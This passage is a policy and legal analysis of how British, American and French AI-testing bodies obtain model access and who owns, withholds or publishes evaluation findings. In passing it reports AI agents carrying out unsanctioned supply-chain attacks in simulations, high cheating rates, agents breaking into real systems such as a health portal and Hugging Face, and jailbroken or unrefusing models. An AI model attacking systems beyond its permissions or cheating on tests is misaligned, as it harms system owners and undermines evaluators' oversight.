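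Developers' rights over the reports are less clear. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it needed time to report back to developers before they released a model, but it did not make clear whether a developer may also read the draft of a public report, remove trade secrets from it, or block it. A right to correct factual errors would do little harm and might improve the reports. A formal veto would be far more serious, though developers already have similar leverage because they can decline to supply their next model.

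Some evidence suggests that developers tolerate criticism. OpenAI's models had the three highest cheating rates in the July report, and the institute still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. On 28 September, the institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust.) This report could warn users, but it appeared 25 days after the release, too late to help them decide whether to adopt the model on the first day.

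Parliament can also obtain information. Kyle had promised to update both Houses on the institute's work, but select committees, the groups of members who scrutinise departments, have pressed for more. In September 2026 the chair of the business committee complained that the institute had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The chair of the science committee sent the AI minister questions about incident reporting and voluntary commitments, and told him that she intended to publish his reply (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*).

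### Copyright and freedom of information

Under section 163 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the Crown owns the copyright in work that its officers or servants produce in the course of their duties. This covers the reports, test questions and software that the institute's civil servants write. A contractor normally owns the copyright in its own work unless the contract transfers it. If the department pays a company to write virology questions under a contract that does not address copyright, the department may have only a licence to use them.

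The web page for the November letter, AI Security Institute (2026), carries the same Open Government Licence as the department's 2023 booklet on the institute. People who want unpublished documents must rely on the Freedom of Information Act 2000.

That Act lets anyone, in any country, ask a public authority for information it holds, and the authority must normally answer within 20 working days. Requests about the institute go to its department. The Act also covers information that someone else holds on the authority's behalf, so the department could not avoid a request by leaving the transcripts on a contractor's server. It could refuse a request under one of the Act's many exemptions, but for some of these it must still release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

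| Section of the Act | What it protects | Public-interest test | Likely use in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 22A | Material awaiting publication, and unfinished research | Yes | Draft reports, early scores |
| 23 | Information from or about the security bodies | No | Work with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| 24 | National security | Yes | Transcripts of working attacks |
| 27 | International relations and other states' confidences | Yes | Results from a foreign institute |
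| 35 | The making of government policy | Yes | Advice to ministers |
| 38 | Health and safety | Yes | Answers about pathogens |
| 41 | Information obtained in confidence | No | A developer's technical documents |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes | The strength of an unreleased model |

Section 41 covers only information that the authority obtained from somebody else. That clearly includes a developer's description of its safeguards. It arguably excludes a score that the institute calculated from its own test, although a developer could reply that every answer behind the score came from its model. If section 41 does not apply, the department can turn to section 43, but it must then show likely harm to somebody's commercial interests and weigh that harm against the public interest. Likely harm is harder to show after the model's release, when anyone with an account can test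 it.

As with requests to the Commission, summaries, correspondence and contracts are probably easier to get than test items, to which several exemptions could apply at once. A requester who is refused can complain to the information regulator and then appeal to a tribunal. Models change every few months, so a score released after a year of appeals would be mainly of historical interest.

Because the institute is part of a ministry, the public can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Parliament left ARIA, the state agency for high-risk research, outside the Act. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, proposed that the institute and ARIA pursue large research projects together. The public could then request the institute's copies of the results, but not results that only ARIA held.

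### Sharing findings with other governments

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together, exchange staff, and share research insights and model access. The two joint reports followed in late 2024. In July 2026 the institute and the American testing centre, CAISI, jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber skills.

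Two more partnerships followed in 2026. On 25 May the institute announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to collaborate on good evaluation practice and share research findings. On 30 June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on ensuring that advanced AI is developed safely and that its risks are rigorously understood and managed. The Australian agreement is more specific about findings. A joint statement normally expresses a political intention, and neither government could expect a court to enforce it.

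An institute can share only what it is free to disclose. Methods and software are easy to share. The British institute gives away much of its software, and other countries' institutes already use Inspect, its open-source testing framework. A score from a pre-deployment test may contain a developer's confidential information, so sharing it with Australia or Germany could require the developer's consent. Transcripts of tests run with a model's safeguards off add a security problem, because every extra copy needs protection. "Sharing findings" could therefore mean a regular exchange of raw evidence or little more than advance notice of a publication, depending on the terms that developers accept.

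On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for a law that would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation. A new regulator would enforce the duty, and the Australian institute would supply the expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the definitions, thresholds and start date are still open. If the law passes, Australia, Britain's partner, would be able to demand tests that Britain can only request. Its ability to share the results with Britain would depend on secrecy rules that nobody has drafted yet.

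### The access dispute of September and October 2026

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same month the American government temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so the British government presumably then held findings about models that British customers could not use. Those findings kept their value because the institute had already run the tests.

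Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a restricted group of partners and did not give it to the institute. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cited the Financial Times, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra.

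Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In the passages quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he stressed that the institute still tested models representing jumps in capability across the industry. This is a reasonable defence if Mythos 5.1 was only a small improvement on its predecessor, but the institute could not check that without the model and had to rely on what the developer or the Americans said.

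Anthropic's explanation fits the evidence better than punishment does, although the exclusion came soon after the institute published its report on the misconduct of agents running on Mythos 5. A company angry with one British evaluator would have had no reason to exclude every other organisation outside the United States, and later reports pointed to the American government.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* placed the request in the context of a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems, including an Australian government health portal.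 The White House reportedly wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Neither company confirmed the request, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The institute tested Astra before its release, which seems to contradict the official's claim unless American agencies had already finished testing it. In that case, the policy determined who tested first and did not exclude the British altogether.

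Testing a model second can still amount to exclusion. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The models were therefore already on the market when the public learned of the request. The institute could test the public versions through an ordinary account, but it had apparently lost the chance to test the models while developers could still fix faults before they reached users. It may also have lost access to versions with the safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot get.

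Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days. That figure probably measures the time between two news stories, since Politico's report appeared on 24 September and the Telegraph reported a change of mind in Washington exactly 17 days later, on 11 October. The gap in access to Mythos 5.1 had begun at least three weeks before Politico's report. Even 17 days is longer than the institute's quickest round of tests.

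In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express reported that he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list all the others. Reports of the White House request had not mentioned Google, so naming Argon did not prove that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, but Narayan admitted that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

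Throughout the dispute, the institute kept all its rights over its existing findings, including the right to hold and use its old scores and transcripts. It published the Astra report on 28 September, four days after the news of the White House request. Its private test items were as good as before, but if the reports are right, it had no unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model to run them on. Owning findings protects a government's knowledge of past models, but most of the decisions it has to make are about the next one.

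Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give the institute a fallback that no company or foreign government can easily withdraw. In 2026 the institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If it had to rely on open models alone, its knowledge of the most advanced cyber capabilities would lag by about that long. Buying ordinary access to released closed models would shorten the delay, though those models' safeguards would hide some of their capabilities.

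More money cannot get the institute access to a model that the developer's own government wants to keep at home. Business Standard called the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised it another £120 million in late October. The money can pay for staff, computers and better tests, which may make developers keener to work with the institute.

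Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access, develop Inspect into an industry standard, and help set requirements for British firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. UKAS could then certify (in conformity assessment terms, accredit) the firms that qualify. Private laboratories would do more of the testing. Ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit, and the firms would have the same difficulty getting unreleased American models.

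A legal power to demand access would need an Act of Parliament. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but he was talking about defending Britain against AI-enabled attacks, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. Such a power would help against a developer that preferred not to cooperate, because refusing could harm its British business. It would help much less if the US government repeated its June restrictions, because the developer would have to break either British or American law, and its staff, computers and model weights are mostly in America.

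## The United States' standards agency, its contractors and its agreements with developers

The US government has jurisdiction over the leading American developers and runs its own testing centre, but the centre needs the developers' consent, as the British institute does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a unit of NIST, the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. It has had agreements for early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2024. The public has seen few of the results, and in June 2026 Trump administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models.

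### A small centre with little power

The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents on its work use the name CAISI. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the centre reports directly to NIST's director and employs only American citizens. Its six teams include one for chemistry and biology, one for cyber security and one that assesses frontier models. None was hiring at the end of September 2026.

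According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) identified Chris Fall as his successor.

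CAISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. The Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, has much more power, and in June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested at least one of them a few days earlier. Transformer concluded that the evaluation had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI therefore had access to its own findings but did not decide whether the government acted on them.

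### The agreements with five developers

CAISI announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do research with the developers.

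By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that the public could not yet use, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The public has never seen most of these evaluations. NIST did not break the total down by developer, subject or amount of work. Forty week-long automated tests would provide much less evidence than forty studies with human participants.

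Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. *US to evaluate upcoming models* listed cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the test subjects. The taskforce gives a small centre help from specialists it could never hire, but it also increases the number of agencies that hold a finding. An intelligence agency that keeps a copy of a transcript will apply its own secrecy rules to it, even if CAISI would prefer otherwise.

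The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This lets evaluators use questions that contain state secrets, such as details of a real weapon, which they could never send to a developer's ordinary servers. If the model runs on a government system, the developer also cannot log the questions. However, the transcripts, and often the scores, become classified too. The developer may then learn that its model has a dangerous ability without learning which question revealed it, unless some of its staff hold security clearances.

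NIST has announced the purpose of the agreements but not published their terms, so outsiders don't know whether a developer may read a draft report or block its publication, or how long CAISI may keep the transcripts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. In May 2026, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and gave no reason.

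### SecureBio and the other outside laboratories

CAISI pays outside laboratories for expertise in biology and chemistry. In NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, the agency asked for bids to create tests that it could use on models before release. It planned to sign several "basic ordering agreements", each for one year with four one-year options. Such an agreement sets the terms for future orders without committing the government to place any.

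NIST signed a basic ordering agreement with SecureBio, the non-profit that later joined the European Commission's consortium, on 14 August 2025. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, gives a ceiling of $3 million and lists a single order for $331,800, dated 17 October 2025. The order is about 11 per cent of the ceiling, which is therefore a poor guide to what SecureBio has earned. Later orders may have raised the total.

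Signature Science (2025), a Texas company with expertise in biological and chemical threats, announced in October 2025 that NIST had chosen it for the same scheme. It too mentioned a $3 million ceiling, but it is unclear whether the laboratories share one ceiling or each have their own. The public entries do not include a statement of work or the terms on data rights. SecureBio may have written new questions, licensed its existing Virology Capabilities Test or run the tests itself, and each would leave NIST with different rights.

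A laboratory that works for two governments can make their results easier to compare, but it can also introduce the same errors into both. If SecureBio's virologists misjudge which step in making a pathogen is hardest, the United States and the European Union may both measure the wrong thing, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

CAISI has a different arrangement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and supplies data for AI models. They announced a joint research agreement in February 2025. Its first product was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that people could ask for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the government chose the subject, experts selected the questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them.

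Scale then ran about 30 frontier models on the test. On average they answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model scored about 67 per cent. More worryingly, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous answered it anyway in most cases, and Scale's researchers found no sign that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Scale announced these results itself, so a CAISI partner can publish findings from joint work. The company wants to build similar tests in other fields and leave the analysis and policy decisions to the government. Scale said it had withheld the data so that models could not learn the answers, but testing commercial models normally exposes the questions to their developers. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. If CAISI uses DualChem on Meta's next model, it will need to be confident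 that the questions have stayed within Scale.

CAISI also works with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, on evaluation methods that keep data confidential, according to ExecutiveGov. These methods could let a laboratory test a model without showing the developer the test questions or receiving a copy of the model. They would reduce the need for promises about logging, though someone would still have to check the software.

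### The legal tools that keep findings closed

Scale's contract is a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created these agreements in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could work with companies. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and knowledge, but it may not pay its partner. The Stevenson-Wydler Act, which governs CRADAs, forbids the government to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it receives from the partner under the agreement.

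The same statute covers information that the joint work produces. If this information would have been confidential had it come from the partner, the laboratory's director may protect it for up to five years, even against a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 41 of the British Act arguably does not cover model scores that government staff calculate, but under a CRADA NIST could withhold such scores for up to five years, which is longer than most models stay on the market. Because the director does not have to use this power, a developer that wants certainty has to get a promise of secrecy into its agreement.

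**The trade-secret exemption.** The American Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. Its fourth exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. A developer's account of how its safeguards work would normally qualify. As in Britain, a model's evaluation score becomes harder to withhold once the model is on sale.

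The Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal law, punishes federal employees who disclose such information without legal authority. CAISI scientists therefore have a strong personal reason to stay silent when it is unclear whether the government or the developer owns a result.

The Act generally covers only records that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls. If a laboratory keeps the raw transcripts and sends NIST only a report, a requester may be unable to get the transcripts. The British Act also covers information that a contractor holds on a department's behalf.

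Federal law gives no copyright to work that government employees write as part of their duties, so anyone may reprint a report by CAISI's staff once it is public. For contractors, the general data-rights clause in federal procurement rules gives the government unlimited rights in data first produced under the contract, including the right to publish it. The contractor can normally use and publish the same data. It can often withhold material that it developed earlier at its own expense and has kept confidential, or limit the government's use of that material.

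This default suits ordinary research but not secret test questions, because either side could release them. NIST could choose a stricter clause for "special works", under which the contractor needs written permission to publish or reuse its work. That would bring SecureBio's American contract closer to the European Commission's standard terms.

**Classification.** An authorised official can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its disclosure could damage national security. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that sets out the system, covers scientific and technological matters related to national security. It forbids classifying information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, but outsiders can seldom tell when officials have done so. Classification overrides a laboratory's contractual right to publish, and a separate exemption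 lets agencies refuse requests for properly classified records.

How these tools apply to CAISI depends on documents that are mostly closed:

| Arrangement | Legal form | Public information on its terms | Likely protection for findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the five developers | Voluntary agreements; it is not public whether they qualify as CRADAs | Purpose only | Trade-secret exemption, promises of confidentiality, classification for some tests |
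| SecureBio and Signature Science | Basic ordering agreements | Value, dates and general subject | A data-rights clause that is not public; classification if the work requires it |
| Scale AI | CRADA | Press accounts | The CRADA statute, including the optional five-year protection |

The most important uncertainty, in the first row, is whether the developer agreements are CRADAs. If they are, NIST has a firm legal basis for withholding even its own scores. If they are not, it has to rely on the trade-secret exemption, on classification, or on the protection that American law gives to internal advice and drafts. A private promise of confidentiality would help NIST show that information is confidential, but no agency can exempt its records from the Act by contract.

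### Why Chinese models get public reports

CAISI has been most open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that defeats safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute jointly evaluated Kimi K3.

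The difference is partly due to how CAISI gets the models. DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3 are open-weight, so CAISI can test them on its own computers. It needs no agreement with their makers, receives no confidential information from them and doesn't risk losing access to future models. With an unreleased American model, CAISI could lose access to the developer's next one, and much of what it knows about the model came from the developer in confidence.

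There is also a political reason to publish reports on Chinese models. A report that a Chinese model is weak or unsafe helps American companies sell theirs, and *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, praised CAISI's public comparisons partly for that reason. Because Chinese models are both openly accessible and politically convenient to criticize, one cannot tell from the reports on them which factor matters more.

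The American models offer better evidence of how access by agreement affects publication. In late 2024, the agency and the British institute published two joint reports on models that American developers had supplied by agreement, so such access does not rule out publication. The British institute still publishes unflattering results about named American models. Supplying access gives developers a say in publication, but how much they and the public learn also depends on what the government wants to release.

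In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. In response, Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials and asked them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build models and tests.

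CAISI and a partner still published some work after the pause. The Kimi K3 evaluation came out a month later, and Scale released DualChem's results after the centre's second change of name. On 24 November the agency asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring how much models help people, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is the administration's term for super intelligence.) The public can thus still see methods, evaluations of Chinese models and a partner's research, but CAISI's own findings on unreleased American models are much harder to find.

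Developers could publish some of those findings themselves. Transformer compared OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. Both companies' reports listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them on terms that kept them out of public documents. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the agreements or CAISI's reports.

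### The voluntary framework of August 2026

The order behind the pause moved much of the authority over cyber testing away from NIST. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They had to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, and several White House officials. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft did not include the Commerce Secretary in this provision.

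The director of the NSA decides where the threshold lies above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers, with three elements:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
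- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access in order to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before a public launch. BGR noted that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days would be enough for automated tests like the British institute's, but tight for slower manual work. This sequence is also consistent with the reported request that American agencies test new models before the British institute does.

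The order does not specify who runs the tests. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way, which would allow CAISI's staff to take part. But the NSA director would decide what their scores mean, at least for cyber capabilities. The framework does not cover biology or chemistry, so SecureBio's work for CAISI would not be part of it.

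The order is also loose about who receives the results, since the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd's letter took this to mean that the NSA director decides when to share. But the sentence giving the director a decision comes after the provisions on both the threshold and sharing, and it more naturally refers to the threshold. If that reading is right, the order does not specify who may release a result, and the framework would have to do so.

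Developers get some protection for what they hand over, because the government's access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a signed agreement or another law. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. It added that companies might face more probing questions about their training data and their own safety tests.

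The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August, officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, while *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Both reports can be true if the companies accepted the plan at the meeting without signing anything.

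The White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order does not classify the framework, although the tests and the threshold are classified. A White House official replied that the government does not need to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

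There are good reasons to hide the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, since a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. These reasons do not apply to the basic rules on who tests, who sees the results and what happens to the transcripts. Small companies in particular may have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they have not read. Londoño (2026) argued against the secrecy in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

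Even the participants have limited knowledge of the final text. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), companies sent back changes to a draft, but officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the finished document, so the companies now rely largely on memory. Axios also learned that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that unreleased models cause. Such an incident occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

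By early December 2026 no agency appeared to have published a result under the framework. The administration had added a second voluntary arrangement, an accord that six companies signed in September. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) compared the accord to the 2023 pledges and called the renamed NIST centre a "bit player" in the current debates. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The developers, rather than CAISI or the NSA, will be the auditors' clients under that accord.

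## France and Singapore, where institutes are assembled from existing bodies

France and Singapore each set up a national AI safety institute without founding a new organisation. The French government grouped four public bodies under a common name, while Singapore gave the title to a university research centre. Neither institute is a legal person, so someone else must own its findings. The British institute isn't a legal person either, but a single department signs its contracts and owns its results, whereas in France the owner can change from one project to the next.

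### Four members and two supervisors

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, France, nine other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on safe AI that led to a network of national institutes. By July, six of the ten countries had named an institute, but France had not, according to LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025). France launched the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted the next summit in Paris.

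INESIA is meant to bring together France's existing specialists in AI evaluation and security without creating a new legal structure, according to its founding announcement, reprinted by Decideo as *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l'Institut national pour l'évaluation*. The announcement lists four bodies as the main members, which leaves room for others.

| Member | Usual work | Legal form |
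|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | National cybersecurity agency | Part of the state |
| PEReN | Data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms | Part of the state |
| Inria | Research in computer science | Public research body with its own legal personality |
| LNE | Measurement and product testing | Public commercial body with its own legal personality |

Two offices steer the institute. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) acts for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) is part of the economy ministry. Each already has influence over one member, because ANSSI is part of the SGDSN and the DGE handles PEReN's administration and finances. Inria and LNE have their own management, so the offices probably need to persuade them more often. Given its security role, the SGDSN will tend to keep a worrying result confidential, while the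 DGE, which promotes French business, may care more about how the result affects a French developer.

LeMagIT reported that INESIA has no authority over developers and mainly gives advisory opinions. LNE (2025) mentions support from France 2030, the state's investment plan, but the government does not appear to have published a separate budget for the institute. Because INESIA has no legal personality, it cannot employ people or hold funds in its own name, so the money for each project has to pass through a member or a ministry.

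This design's main advantage is that INESIA could draw on experienced people immediately. LNE alone reports having done more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in fields such as language processing, image processing and robotics. But much of that experience predates today's frontier models, and measuring how often a system misreads an image is a different skill from finding out how much help a model can give with a pathogen.

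### The programme for 2026 and 2027

INESIA took a year to publish a work programme. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026) described a roadmap of eleven projects for 2026 and 2027, organised under three themes and a working group that serves all three.

Four projects support regulation. At least 16 national authorities enforce the AI Act in France, and INESIA will supply them with evaluation tools. The DGE will hold quarterly meetings to update members on changes in how the Act applies. ANSSI and PEReN will build an open-source library for testing detectors of AI-generated text, images, sound and video, with help from Viginum, the state's service against foreign digital interference. The fourth project, SEPIA, concerns the security of AI products, and ANSSI has led it since 2025. Its members are cataloguing known attacks and defences and will develop evaluations and penetration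 tests (authorised attempts to break into a system).

SEPIA also involves outside bodies, namely the defence ministry's AI agency and the security evaluation centres that ANSSI licenses. Third-party auditors, probably approved by ANSSI, will run the finished tests. France is therefore having public laboratories write the tests together, but it expects a market of auditors to run at least some of them.

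The second theme is closest to the work of the British and American institutes. LeMagIT observed that outsiders generally have to accept developers' assessments of the gravest risks, such as cyber attacks and biological or nuclear weapons. INESIA wants to provide a counterweight to those assessments. Its members will pick out the most useful research, assess ways of reducing the risks and build test datasets, first for models and then for AI agents. They may share the results with other countries' institutes. This work prepares for testing, but LeMagIT mentions no plan to test particular models before their release.

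The third theme consists of open challenges on specific evaluation tasks, with details still to come. Meanwhile, the working group will build shared software and hardware, maintain datasets and test scripts, and rank models and agents. The roadmap gives no public dates for the most important of these products. Coordinating bodies are especially prone to this weakness because each member has its own hierarchy and deadlines. INESIA, for example, has no authority to order Inria to finish its work.

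### Who owns a French finding

Only a body with legal personality can sign a contract, so if a developer offered INESIA early access to a model, the state, Inria or LNE would have to sign for the French side. If the state signed through ANSSI and later wanted help from Inria's researchers, the original contract would need a clause allowing the state to bring Inria in. Otherwise Inria would need its own confidentiality agreement, because it is a separate legal person.

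Under French copyright law, ownership of a report can depend on whose name is on the cover. When one person or organisation initiates a work, directs it and publishes it under its own name, and the contributions merge into a whole, the law treats the result as a "collective work" and presumes that the person or organisation named on it is the owner. If the contributors created the work together as equals, they own it jointly and have to agree on its use. A report with only INESIA's name on it would fit the first rule badly, because INESIA is not a legal person. The state could claim the report on the ground that its two offices steer the institute, and Inria or LNE could reply that its researchers wrote half of it.

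The members can avoid this by agreeing in advance who keeps a jointly written test and who may publish the scores. A framework agreement is the natural place to settle those terms. Inria and LNE signed one on AI evaluation shortly after the Seoul summit, covering the creation of tests and the infrastructure to run them.

Two publications by INESIA's members suggest how they handle the problem in practice. Days after the institute's launch, ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, published *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), an analysis of the cyber risks of AI. Experts from the other three members, Inria, LNE and PEReN, contributed, as did the data protection authority (CNIL) and the defence ministry's AI agency. ANSSI nevertheless led the work and put its name to it, and foreign partners, including the German and Canadian cybersecurity agencies, co-signed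 the English version. If this counts as a collective work, it belongs to the state, because ANSSI is part of the state.

The second case is PANAME, a software library that helps companies test what a model reveals about its training data, which they may need to know to work out the model's status under EU data protection law. CNIL (2026) invited public administrations and companies to try the library, in a call open from 26 February to 28 March. The call presents PANAME as a joint effort of CNIL, PEReN, ANSSI and Inria. The first three are all parts of the state, so the four bodies make up only two legal persons, the state and Inria. Any dispute over the software would probably be between those two.

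Neither publication reports results from a secret test of a frontier model, so both are easy cases. They indicate that members sign publications in their own names, alone or in small groups, and that an outside regulator can join a group without joining INESIA. A company that runs PANAME on its own model would produce a first-party assessment and could keep the result to itself, regardless of who owns the software.

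INESIA plans to make much of its work open, including datasets and test scripts. Only a copyright holder can grant an open-source licence, so this work still needs an owner. Open release is sensible for software but would expose any published questions to contamination.

Bruno Sportisse, Inria's chief executive, has argued for keeping some of the tests private. In Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse : "L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau"*, a report on one of his press conferences, he said that developers become interested in talking to Inria when it has proprietary test benches. On this view, secret tests help Inria negotiate with developers as well as measure their models, because a developer may give access to a model in return for learning something about it that its own staff did not know. INESIA could still publish the software and keep only the questions secret, but its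 members would then have to decide which of them holds the questions.

Sportisse also thinks that model evaluation will remain unachievable if developers refuse to share certain information, such as the weights. INESIA has no legal power to make them share it, but the European Commission does and can appoint outside experts to use that power. Inria or LNE could presumably accept such an appointment, whereas INESIA could not easily do so in its own name. The French experts would then work under the Commission's secrecy rules, and the French government would have no automatic right to read their findings.

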